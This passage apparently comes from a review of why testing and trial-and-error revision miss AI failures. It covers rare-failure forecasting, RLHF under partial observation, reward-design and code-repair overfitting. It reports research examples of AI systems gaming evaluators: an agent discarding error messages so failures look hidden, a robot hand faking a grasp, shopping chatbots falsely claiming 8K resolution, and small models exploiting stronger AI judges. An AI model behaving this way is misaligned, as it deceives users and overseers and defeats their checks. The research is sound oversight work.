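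These tests drew the evaluation and deployment prompts from the same source, and the simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times as large as the evaluations. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) later reported less encouraging results on real user prompts that a filter had marked as toxic. It forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models tested.

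They trace the errors to three sources. Random noise in the top few scores usually pushes the forecast up. The scores may also follow a curve instead of a line, which can push the forecast either way. Finally, a rare kind of prompt may be absent from the test set, which makes the forecast too low. In one experiment, they asked a model to keep a password secret and made 0.32% of the prompts specially optimized attacks. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. When the test set had none, the line described how the model responded to ordinary attempts, which gave little indication of how it would respond to an optimized one.

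No forecaster can fix this if the scores on common prompts carry no information about the rare ones, so Schwarzer and Niekum changed the model. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, and trained the model so that the forecast from the test set matched the result in the deployment. On passwords held out from training, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leak far less likely. A model trained this way might lower its risk score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply, in a part the score does not cover. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from one trained model and found no leaks, but they used only the kinds of prompt it was trained on.

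### Measuring a known failure more cheaply

Other methods estimate the probability of a bad answer to a particular prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them when it answered each one 10,000 times. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. An automatic judge classified the answers. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag 63% of the requests even if every answer were harmless. Olmo's lower figure suggests that this judge made such errors less often, at least on Olmo's answers.

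Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that fails often, sampled from that version, and weighted each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. Suppose the unsafe version gives harmful answers 50 times in 500, and the original is 10,000 times less likely to give each of them. The estimated rate for the original is 10% divided by 10,000, or one in 100,000. In their tests, the estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also found that harmless rewordings of a request could change its risk by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate figure for one wording may be badly wrong for another.

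Reichherzer and colleagues create their unsafe version by reversing the effect of safety training, going past the model's state before that training until the failure is common. They measure the failure rate there and how fast it is changing, then extrapolate back to the safety-trained model. In 41 tests, 37 estimates were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. The method estimated rates as low as about one in 100,000 using around 1,000 labeled answers. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) gives a way to score such estimates that can penalize underestimates more heavily than overestimates, which is useful when missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm.

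All these methods require defining the failure first. They can show that a known failure is ten times rarer than a clean run could establish, but they would not have revealed any of the 99 remaining modes in the example unless someone had already thought to look for it.

### When the statistics do not apply

The reviewers of the age program in the first section tested only their own birth dates. If they had entered 1,000 similar dates and found no errors, the rule of three would have given an upper limit of 0.3% on the error rate. But a third of the customers were born before 1970 and would have received a wrong age. The limit is calculated correctly, but it applies only to customers with birth dates like the reviewers'.

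Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to use the failure rate in one environment to predict the rate in another. Small differences matter most for rare failures. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of prompts can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still have very different worst cases in a large enough deployment. When they drew the test prompts for their password experiment only from the mildest kind of attack, the squared error of the forecast rose from 3.08 to 13.83.

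Tests are often less independent than they look. A team might generate 3,000 prompts by filling names and places into 30 templates. If all prompts from a template pass or fail together, the team has effectively run 30 tests, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 10% instead of 0.1%.

After a revision, tests that the old version passed are evidence about the new version only where its behavior is unchanged. A programmer who edits one isolated function may be able to show that the rest of the program works as before, but retraining a language model can change its behavior anywhere. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad fix can reduce reliability by any amount, and that the only way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the software for a long time afterward. According to Cobb and Mills, Adams traced most failures to an attempt to fix an earlier one, though they cite this as part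 of a case against debugging.

A team that revises until all tests pass will also often stop at a version that passed by luck, even if it writes new tests every time. If ten successive versions are equally bad and each has a 5% chance of passing all its tests by luck, the chance that at least one of them passes is about 40%.

Language models may also act differently when they recognize a test, and a clean run is then weak evidence about their behavior in use.

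Cheaper computing has made it possible to run far more tests than in 1993. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini agree, but argue that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the simulation is accurate and whether the program that judges the results can be trusted. They also say that their earlier paper, contrary to a common reading, never claimed a fixed limit to what testing can establish, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. The limit, they say, depends on the system and on the evidence available about it.

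### Finite tests that certify an agent

Sampling treats the system as a black box, so a clean test doesn't guarantee how the system will behave in the next situation. If the tester knows how the system makes decisions, a few answers can be enough to determine its behavior in every situation. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) set out to design such a "driver's test" for robots. They call a robot exactly aligned in an environment if, from every starting point, it does as well under the human's reward function as any robot could.

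The paper's main theorem assumes that the robot is rational, meaning it always picks an option that is best under its own reward function. It also assumes that this reward function is a weighted sum of features that the human also uses, so only the weights are unknown.

In an invented example, a delivery robot can take one of three routes. Route A delivers three parcels, route B delivers five but scratches a door, and route C delivers nothing. The human values a parcel at 1 and a scratch at −5, so the routes are worth 3, 0 and 0 to the human. The robot values a parcel at v and a scratch at −s, and the tester doesn't know either number. If the robot answers that it prefers A to C, then v is positive. If it answers that it prefers A to B, then s is greater than 2v. Any rational robot that gives both answers will always take route A. The tester can therefore certify it for an unlimited number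 of trips with two questions, whereas 3,000 trips without a failure would still leave a possible failure rate of 0.1%.

Watching the robot choose route A would not be enough, because a robot with v = s = 0 has no preference and might take route A throughout the test and route B the next day. Brown and colleagues show that no test can verify exact alignment if the tester can ask only for actions. A short test is possible if the tester can ask for the robot's weights, its reward in particular states, the long-run value it assigns to states and actions, or its preferences between courses of action.

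The certificate also applies only to the environment it was designed for. Suppose another building has a route D, which delivers eight parcels and scratches two doors. The human values this at −2. A robot with s = 2.2v passes the test above, but it values D at 3.6v and A at 3v, so in the new building it takes D. Brown and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a tester who can build the test environments can verify the robot's alignment across an infinite family of environments by observing its complete policy in just two.

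Checking a robot's values in this way is easier than teaching them. In Amin and colleagues' model, teaching takes more corrections as the tolerance for error shrinks, while checking still takes two test environments. But the tester needs to know what the human wants, and the robot has to be rational and answer truthfully. Nobody can currently establish these things for a large language model, or list features that cover everything its users care about. Brown and colleagues offer only an approximate test for humans who cannot state their reward function and robots that cannot report theirs, which they tried in a driving simulation.

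Mathematical proof is another way to cover every situation with a finite amount of work. Cobb and Mills recommend it over debugging, and report that IBM used some of their methods to write the software for a typewriter that millions of people used for more than six years without reporting a failure. Cobb and Mills promoted these methods and chose which projects to describe, so the case shows what is possible more than what is typical. Littlewood and Strigini expected better tools to reduce errors in proofs, but saw a deeper problem in that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings. A proof also takes the specification as given. If the hospital's rule is to log users out 30 minutes after login, a proof can confirm that the program always does so, even when a nurse is halfway through a note.

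## When the evaluator sees only part of each behavior

A larger sample of tests tightens limits such as the rule of three, but it does not reveal a hidden attribute.

An early example, involving a simulated robot hand, comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which describes a method, developed with DeepMind, for teaching a task without writing a reward function. A person watches two short video clips of the system's behavior and picks the one closer to the goal. The system fits a reward model to these choices, trains on it, and asks for more comparisons where it is least certain. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the same task, but it produced a less elegant backflip.

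In another task, the hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Instead, it learned to move between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators approved of these clips, so training reinforced the trick. More comparisons from the same camera would have reinforced it further. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth without changing their task.

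### What training maximizes when evaluators have to guess

Training on human judgments of this kind is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it later became a standard way to train chatbots. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyzed what it produces when evaluators see only part of what happens. Their model has four parts:

- A run, s, is everything that happens in one attempt at the task. Its true value to the evaluator is G(s).
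- An observation, O(s), is what the evaluator sees of the run, such as a video or a log file. Different runs can produce the same observation.
- A belief, B(s′ | o), is the probability that an evaluator who has seen observation o assigns to each run s′ that might have produced it.
- Given two observations, the evaluator tends to choose the one with the higher expected value under this belief. The larger the difference, the more reliably they choose it.

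The frequency of each choice therefore reveals how much better one observation looks than another. With enough comparisons, the reward model learns how good each run looks to the evaluator:

G_obs(s) = the sum over all runs s′ of B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′).

Standard RLHF assumes the evaluator saw everything, so it treats G_obs as G. J is the average true value of a policy's runs, and J_obs is their average apparent value. People want a policy with a high J, but training optimizes for J_obs.

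Two kinds of error separate these averages. The overestimation error, E⁺, is the average amount by which a policy's runs look better than they are, counting zero for runs that don't. The underestimation error, E⁻, is the average amount by which they look worse than they are. It follows that

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

A policy can raise its apparent value by doing better work, but also by increasing E⁺ or reducing E⁻. Lang and colleagues define a failure for each of these alternatives:

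- A policy shows deceptive inflation, relative to some reference policy, if it has a higher E⁺ and a higher J_obs. It looks better partly because evaluators overestimate it more.
- A policy shows overjustification if it has a lower E⁻ and a lower J. It gives evaluators a fairer impression of its work, but at the expense of the work. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting documenting last week's progress, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

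Both definitions depend only on results, so a policy can meet them without any intention to deceive.

Their main theorem assumes that a given run always produces the same observation. If π* is a truly optimal policy that does not maximize J_obs, and π_obs is a policy that maximizes J_obs but is not truly optimal, then relative to π*, π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

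The equation above gives a short proof. By assumption, π_obs has a higher J_obs and a lower J than π*, so J_obs − J is larger for π_obs. This difference equals E⁺ − E⁻, so π_obs must have a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻ or both. A higher E⁺ together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a lower E⁻ together with the lower J is overjustification.

The theorem does not establish how much true value is lost, and the loss could be very small. It also assumes that evaluators calculate expected values consistently. Real people don't, but Lang and colleagues consider the assumption optimistic and expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad. The result extends to direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains on human choices without a separate reward model.

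If evaluators reasoned perfectly and knew which policy they were judging, their overestimates and underestimates would cancel out, and J_obs would equal J. But a revision loop produces a new policy in every round, so evaluators usually judge a policy they don't yet know.

### A failed installation that leaves no trace

Lang and colleagues illustrate both failures with an agent that installs software while an evaluator reads its log. The agent first installs the drivers for a graphics card, which is worth 1. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on the card. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also tell the computer to discard error messages, so that a failure leaves no trace in the log. The evaluator dislikes a hidden failure a little more than a visible one, so a hidden failure subtracts 6.

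A run is therefore worth 11 if CUDA works, −4 after a visible failure, −5 after a hidden failure, and 1 if the agent stops after the drivers. If a log lists only the drivers, the agent may have stopped there or hidden a failure. An evaluator who considers both equally likely would value the log at −2, halfway between 1 and −5, which is better than the −4 for a visible failure.

The table shows two cases. In the first, CUDA installs successfully half the time, and the evaluator puts a 50% chance on a hidden failure when the log mentions only the drivers. In the second, CUDA installs successfully 10% of the time, and the evaluator puts that chance at 90%. Bold marks the best option in each column.

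| After installing the drivers, the agent | True value (50% success) | Apparent value (50% suspicion) | True value (10% success) | Apparent value (90% suspicion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 | **1** | −4.4 |
| tries CUDA and logs errors | **3.5** | 3.5 | −2.5 | **−2.5** |
| tries CUDA and discards errors | 3 | **4.5** | −3.4 | −2.9 |

At 50% suspicion, training produces an agent that discards its errors. This is deceptive inflation, because evaluators overestimate this agent by an average of 1.5, whereas they would correctly judge the agent that logs errors. Training favors discarding errors whenever suspicion is below 5/6. Once the agent does this, every log that mentions only the drivers comes from a run with a hidden failure, so the correct level of suspicion would be 100%.

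Greater suspicion causes a different problem when CUDA will probably fail. The agent should stop after installing the drivers, but an evaluator with 90% suspicion would mistake this for a hidden failure. Training therefore produces an agent that openly attempts the CUDA installation and usually fails. This behavior, called overjustification, reduces true value by 3.5.

In another example, the agent may install NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. A successful installation normally leaves no message, and neither does skipping it. Success is worth 5, failure is worth −1, and an attempt is equally likely to succeed or fail. If evaluators are 90% confident that silence means success, skipping the installation looks worth 4.5, although it is worth nothing. A real attempt is worth 2 but looks worth only 1.75, so the trained agent skips the installation. If evaluators are only 10% confident,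 the agent installs NumPy with the most detailed logging available, which fills the log with messages the evaluators don't want to read.

Lang and colleagues checked these calculations by training policies on the choices of simulated evaluators. In the CUDA example, the switch from discarding errors to logging them occurred exactly where the theory predicted. In the NumPy example, all but four of the tested settings matched the prediction. A team revising its instructions to evaluators could therefore go wrong with either "distrust silence" or "trust silence." Evaluators wouldn't have to guess if the log recorded whether the agent had tried to install CUDA and what happened.

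### Correcting for what evaluators believe

Designers who can't improve the evaluators' view may still be able to interpret their feedback better. Lang and Forré (2025) apply this idea to the robot hand in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. If the designers know that an evaluator believed the hand had grasped the ball, they can treat the approval as evidence that grasping is good, rather than evidence that hovering in front of the camera is good.

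Lang and colleagues tested such a correction in four versions of the installation examples, with simulated evaluators whose beliefs they knew exactly. Standard RLHF never found the best policy, and the corrected method found it in three of the four versions. They attribute one of these successes to luck, because the feedback did not contain enough information to identify the best policy.

The missing information, called ambiguity, consists of all the changes to the true values that would leave every choice the evaluator makes unchanged. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent arranged to discard errors. If an evaluator who sees this log considers both cases equally likely, the feedback reveals only the average value of the two kinds of success. The true values are both 10, but values of 0 for success with error logging and 20 for success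 without it would fit the feedback equally well. A system that inferred 0 and 20 would learn to discard errors, even with a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs and unlimited comparisons.

The NumPy example has no such ambiguity, even though a log that doesn't mention NumPy could mean either that the agent skipped the installation or that the installation succeeded quietly. The value of a run is the sum of the values of its steps, and the evaluator's choices between other logs determine the value of skipping. The value of a quiet success then follows from how the evaluator rates the unclear log. Lang and colleagues also prove that when there is no ambiguity, sufficiently small errors in the assumed beliefs lead to only small errors in the inferred values.

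Nobody could write down an evaluator's beliefs about every possible run of a complex system. Lang and Forré therefore assume that people think in terms of a limited number of features, and that the value of a run is a weighted sum of those features. The designers want to learn the weights, and they can recover the value of every run if each combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations that the evaluator has at some point believed to occur.

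Suppose a care robot's runs have two features, whether it relieves an itch and whether it causes pain. If evaluators always believe the robot is gentle, the designers can't learn from their feedback how much they object to pain. If the evaluators instead rate one clip 4, believing it shows gentle scratching, and another −6, believing it shows painful scratching, the weight for relief is 4 and the weight for pain is −10. These weights are correct even if the evaluators were wrong about both clips, as long as the designers know what the evaluators believed. The designers could therefore use simulated clips to find out how much evaluators object to pain.

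This correction still requires measuring the hidden attribute. If the robot hurts a patient in a clip that looks gentle, evaluators will rate it 4. The designers can correct this to −6 only if a force sensor or some other instrument shows that the run was painful. By modeling evaluators' beliefs, designers can learn how bad a hidden attribute is, but not when it occurs. Lang and Forré's work is also entirely theoretical. They suggest using large pretrained models to represent evaluators' beliefs, because nobody has an explicit list of the features people use.

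### Rewards that a language model revises

Automated revision loops face the same limits when a model judges behavior from video. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares six published methods of automated reward design on 21 simulated robot tasks from four collections, with Claude Opus 5 writing the reward functions. A typical search ran for five rounds, with eight candidate rewards per round, and trained one policy on each candidate, for a total of 40.

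Five of the methods could use the benchmarks' own performance measures during the search. The sixth, RDA, relied on a model that judged still frames from videos of each policy. REvolve, which keeps several groups of rewards and recombines them, performed best on three of the four task collections. RDA did better on the fourth, a set of walking and crawling tasks for a humanoid robot. No other method consistently beat the rest. RDA's results were uneven on the humanoid and care tasks, and the researchers suspect that video often doesn't show whether such tasks succeeded.

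Further iterations brought diminishing returns, probably because most rewards were weighted sums and later rounds mainly adjusted the weights. In a separate test of one of the methods, Eureka, the researchers fixed the number of candidate rewards at 16. Spreading them over several rounds of revision did better than writing all 16 at once on only three of ten tasks.

They also measured the distance between each round's best reward and the benchmark's own reward. The distance is 0 for rewards that lead to the same optimal policies and about 0.7 for unrelated ones. Over five rounds, with four methods and ten table-top tasks, it fell significantly in one of the 40 combinations of method and task and rose significantly in ten. Rewards closer to the benchmark's own did not reliably score higher. So a loop can improve behavior without bringing the text of the specification closer to a reference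 version, which is another reason to judge a specification by the behavior it produces.

The two researchers rated completion for 257 video clips from all four collections. The table compares their average rating with the average benchmark score, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Tasks | Correlation (95% interval) | Average benchmark score | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table-top manipulation (Meta-World) | 0.78 (0.60 to 0.89) | 0.67 | 0.69 |
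| Simple simulated bodies (Gym MuJoCo) | 0.57 (0.38 to 0.72) | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Care for a patient (Assistax) | 0.36 (0.00 to 0.76) | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Humanoid walking and crawling (HumanoidBench) | 0.26 (0.04 to 0.47) | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The low correlations for care and humanoid tasks seem to have opposite causes. The raters scored the care tasks too generously because the arm reached the patient and held a plausible pose, but the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool touched its target. A better camera would help. On the humanoid tasks, the benchmark gave too much reward for upright forward movement that the raters did not regard as walking, so the reward itself needs improvement. Of 67 humanoid policies, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two policies by hand that earned comparable rewards,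 one by hopping backward and the other by rocking in place.

The same collection includes a separate reward designed to represent a patient's preferences, and the care policy that pressed painfully hard on a patient's arm scored poorly on it. The simulator therefore contained the information missing from the video.

These ratings are weak evidence about people in general. Both raters were authors who knew the study's purpose but not which method had produced each clip. They agreed well on completion (a correlation of 0.83) but less well on whether the movement looked natural (0.54). The claim about the nine humanoid policies needs less statistical support, because few people would mistake flailing for walking.

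The AI judge was also less accurate on high-scoring policies, where its ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on average, almost twice as much as on other policies. The human raters' average difference stayed near 0.23 at every level of performance. A loop that relies on such a judge may therefore get its least reliable guidance when choosing between good policies. The judge also scored some clips whose camera angle hid the outcome. The researchers discovered this only when people watched the clips, and they then rendered the clips again from a better angle.

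### Approval that rises faster than correctness

Chatbots can also learn to influence what evaluators believe. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained shopping chatbots to advise customers played by a larger language model. The chatbot could see each product's features, but the customer had to ask about them. The customer decided whether to buy and judged the service before learning whether the product was suitable. True utility, measured separately, was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked a required feature. Otherwise, it was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price the customer paid.

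As training went on, satisfaction rose steadily while true utility fell below zero, meaning that customers would on average have done better to buy nothing. In one conversation, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution, and the chatbot claimed that two of the three televisions had it when none did.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. In the paper's shopping tests, RLHF also increased all four kinds of misleading language it measured: empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims, and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements).

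Using experts or programmers' tools does not guarantee accurate evaluation. Lang and Forré describe an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2024) in which trained models led human evaluators with limited time or expertise to overestimate how well the models answered questions and wrote programs. In another experiment they cite, a language model altered a file without a simulated evaluator's knowledge, which made an unfinished checklist look complete.

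A more capable judge does not reliably solve this problem either. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports on language models trained against AI judges, on tasks whose answers a program can't check. With enough training, Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model, learned patterns that exploited much stronger judges, including GPT-4.1. As with a mostly accurate reward, the search only has to find something the judge overrates.

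### Information that restores a judge's accuracy

Liang and colleagues tested one remedy, letting evaluators see what happened after the conversation. In this version of the training, a language model simulated the outcome of the customer's decision, such as whether the television really had 8K resolution, before the evaluator judged the service. They then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two chatbots, one trained with simulated outcomes and the other without. Participants rated their satisfaction before and after learning whether their purchase met their requirements.

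| Result with human shoppers | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A team that collected only immediate ratings would have thought the two chatbots equally good. The outcome showed a large difference between them, even though the kind of shopper and the rating scale were the same. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, a shopper's first rating had no significant correlation with the true utility of the purchase, so even a very large number of these ratings would have been a poor guide to which conversations had helped.

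The remedy works because the simulated outcome does not depend on what the chatbot told the customer. A chatbot can raise a customer's expectations by exaggerating, but this does not change whether the television has 8K resolution. The simulator can stay unaffected by the chatbot's claims if its prompt leaves out the conversation. Its predictions may still be inaccurate, but the chatbot can't make them more favorable by lying to the customer.

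The shopping tasks had unusually simple outcomes: a product either met the customer's requirement or didn't. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that advice with complicated, long-term consequences would need a more elaborate simulation. Even with hindsight, an evaluator learns only about attributes that affect the outcome they see. Customers of the age program would be satisfied with their correct ages while their birth dates were in a public file.

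Other kinds of information have helped in particular cases. The robot hand's evaluators needed cues about depth. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* recommends giving AI judges direct measurements, such as a robot's speed if the task is about speed. A new method in the paper gave the judge such data and outperformed RDA, but it also made four other changes, so the gain can't be credited to the data alone. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, a stronger reference judge rated models higher when they were trained with judges that reasoned before scoring than with judges that didn't. This advantage depended on training the reasoning judges on the reference judge's reasoning and letting them reason at sufficient length. However, these were also the judges that the small model learned to exploit.

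Lang and colleagues suggest combining many judgments based on partial observations, which are easy to collect, with a few based on full observations, which take more work. An occasional disk audit would similarly make the leaking program's fault learnable. They also suggest letting evaluators question the agent about what it did, but nobody has a reliable way to ensure that the answers reflect what the agent knows.

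These remedies all require somebody to suspect which attribute is missing. The engineers could add lines for depth because they had noticed that the hand wasn't holding the ball, and Liang and colleagues knew that customers cared about resolution. Hidden problems that nobody suspects are central to AI alignment researcher John Wentworth's doubts about iteration. In the earlier example with an invisible attribute, the reviewers observed nothing that would have led them to look for it.

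## How revisions overfit to the cases that prompted them

Reviewers who see a fault clearly can still write a revision that helps with little beyond the case that prompted it. This mistake resembles overfitting, in which a trained model matches its training examples more closely than the pattern behind them.

### A definition of overfitting for specifications

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, define overfitting for reward functions. They call the combination of a learning algorithm, its settings and an environment a learning context. Let D₁ be the contexts in which designers tried their rewards, and D the full range of contexts in which someone might use them. Write M(r, D) for the average true performance, across D, of the policies that training produces with reward r. A reward r₁ is overfit to D₁ if there is another reward r₂ such that

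M(r₁, D₁) > M(r₂, D₁) and M(r₁, D) < M(r₂, D).

So r₁ does better than r₂ in the situations the designers looked at but worse overall. The definition extends to any specification if D₁ stands for the observed situations and D for all situations that arise in use.

The alternative r₂ can be the version before the revision. Suppose a chatbot correctly handles 90% of the conversations that reviewers have read and 80% of all conversations. The team adds rules for the failures it has read about, and the chatbot now gets 100% of the reviewed conversations right but only 75% of all conversations. The new rules are overfit, because the old ones did better overall.

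The definition sets no minimum size for the loss. A specification that is far better than its rivals in D₁ counts as overfit even if one of them is only slightly better across D. The definition also excludes ties. The age program's reviewers would have seen correct ages from both C and D, so the specification that produced C was not strictly better where they looked. Such a tie is just as much of a problem for a team revising a specification, because the surfaced cases improve while the behavior elsewhere stays bad.

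### Reward design by trial and error

Most reward designers work in a way that invites overfitting. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners, and 22 had used trial and error to refine their most recent reward function. Eighteen judged their rewards by watching the trained agent, and seven had changed a reward after seeing the agent exploit a loophole.

To measure the consequences, the researchers used a small grid game called Hungry Thirsty. Food is in one corner and water in another, and the goal is for the agent to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. Thirst returns with a 10% chance on each step, and the agent then has to walk back to the water. A reward function for this game is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

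Booth and colleagues chose each number from nine values, discarded the lists that were obviously wrong, and kept 5,196. They trained ten agents with each reward in each setting and ranked the rewards by how many steps the agents spent fed during training. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The discount factor in the table sets how much weight later rewards get, and the learning rate sets how strongly each experience changes the agent.

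| What changed between the two rankings | Rewards compared | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Learning algorithm (six pairs) | 107 | −0.08 to 0.25 |

Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.07 means that if one reward beats another in the first setting, it has about a 53% chance of beating it in the second. Averaged over 1,000 further runs, one reward led to about 94,300 fed steps with a discount factor of 0.8 and about 12,600 with 0.99.

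These correlations probably overstate the problem somewhat. Ten agents per reward is a small sample, and random variation between runs pushes τ toward zero. The score also covers the whole of training, so a reward ranks lower if it teaches the right behavior slowly. But the researchers repeated the most extreme comparisons 1,000 times and the differences remained, so a reward that works well in one setting can fail in another.

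### What experts got wrong in a small game

Booth and colleagues also asked 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, most of them doctoral students, to design a reward for the game. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, with a $10 bonus for the ten best agents. The researchers counted a reward as valid if the best policy under it performed as well as the best policy under the true goal. Of the 30 final rewards, 25 (83%) were valid when food and water were in neighboring corners, but only 14 (47%) were valid when they were as far apart as possible.

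The experts thought aloud as they worked, and 83% of them rated how good it was to be in each state. They typically gave the highest rating to being fed and not thirsty, the lowest to being hungry and thirsty, and something in between to the other two. But the agent maximizes the total over all its steps, so a mediocre state that it can stay in forever may be worth more than a good one that takes effort to reach. Only 30% of the experts mentioned anything like this.

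One expert's reward gave 1 point for a step spent fed and not thirsty, 0.5 for a step with one of the two problems, and −0.05 for a step with both. This ranking is sensible for individual states, but an agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking is hungry and not thirsty, so it collects 0.5 on every step without ever eating. By a rough calculation, an agent that goes back and forth between food and water averages 0.62 points a step if they are three steps apart, so making the trip is better. If they are nine steps apart, it usually gets thirsty before it reaches the food and averages only 0.39, so the best policy is to stay at the water, as Booth and colleagues found.

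The game moved the food and water to random corners each time an expert trained a new agent. An expert who trained only the required three agents had about a 30% chance of never seeing them in opposite corners. A reward like this one would then have looked correct in every test.

The experts also discarded rewards that might have worked better for other people. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that clearly outperformed their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. With one of these algorithms, a reward that one expert discarded produced about 138,000 fed steps, while the reward the expert chose instead produced about 1,000.

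The 15 in 22 figure is weaker evidence of overfitting than it looks. The experts tried about four rewards each, so each expert's discarded rewards had roughly nine chances to beat the final one under some algorithm. Overfitting, by definition, also requires the final reward to be better where the expert had tried it, and the measure doesn't show this because it left out the expert's own algorithm and settings. The bonus depended only on performance in the expert's own setup, so the experts had no reason to care about other algorithms.

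All of this evidence comes from one toy game, as Booth and colleagues acknowledge. They could measure overfitting because the game has a known true goal, which most real projects lack. A larger task might make designers more careful, but it would also give them more ways to make mistakes. They suggest defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as a setting that helps a particular algorithm learn. A team can then keep revising the training reward and still compare every version against the same statement of the goal.

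### Program repairs that pass the visible tests

Software engineers have better data on overfitting because they can test a repaired program on cases that were not used to repair it. Automated repair tools search for an edit that makes a faulty program pass its tests. Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, tried two such tools on faulty student programs from an introductory course. Each assignment had two independent sets of tests. The tools used the instructor's tests to find a repair, and the researchers used the other set to judge it. A repair counted as successful if it passed all of the instructor's tests, but the median successful repair passed only 75% of the other set.

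Repairs did the most damage to programs that already passed most of their tests. With these programs, the tools were at least as likely to break other behavior as to fix it, because most of the behavior a repair could change was already correct. The same is true of a specification late in its revision loop, so late revisions may need more checking than early ones, even though they look smaller.

More complete test suites led to better repairs. Tests the instructor wrote from the requirements also worked better than tests a program generated from a correct solution. The students overfitted too. They could see only how many tests they had passed, and their final corrections still often failed the held-out tests. The tools did no worse than the students. The programs were about 20 lines long and had ten tests or fewer, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about professional software.

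Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, repeated the comparison with language models and 449 real issues from Python projects. For each issue, a model wrote a patch and a separate procedure generated a test from the issue's description. If the patch failed, the model could revise the patch or the test up to 15 times. The researchers then ran the project's own tests, which the model had not seen. These are the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

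| Patches | Passed the generated test | Failed the hidden tests | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempts | 229 | 50 | 21.8% |
| Revised until the generated test passed | 22 | 14 | 63.6% |
| Both | 251 | 64 | 25.5% |

A patch that passed the generated test was much less likely to be correct if the model had revised it to pass. Part of this difference arose because the revised patches were for issues on which the first attempt had failed, and those were probably harder. Some generated tests were also wrong, and revising a correct patch to pass a wrong test can break it. Revision broke two correct patches, and one of the eight patches it appeared to fix had already been correct. Revision therefore resolved a net five more issues, although 22 more patches passed the generated test.

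Hiding the generated test from the model did not solve the problem. When the model learned only whether its patch had passed, 13 of the 18 revised patches that passed the generated test failed the hidden tests. Better tests helped much more. When the researchers gave the model the project's own acceptance tests, only 13 of the 223 passing patches broke something else.

Newer agents still overfit, especially on large programs. Zhao and colleagues measured the gap between each program's pass rates on visible and held-out tests. The gap at the 90th percentile, where the worst tenth of runs begins, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so some small programs had large gaps too. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but more rounds of revision did not reliably close them, and in several settings the worst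 gaps grew. *Countdown-Code* points out that a program can pass visible tests and fail held-out ones without any reward hacking, for instance because the model made an honest but incomplete attempt.

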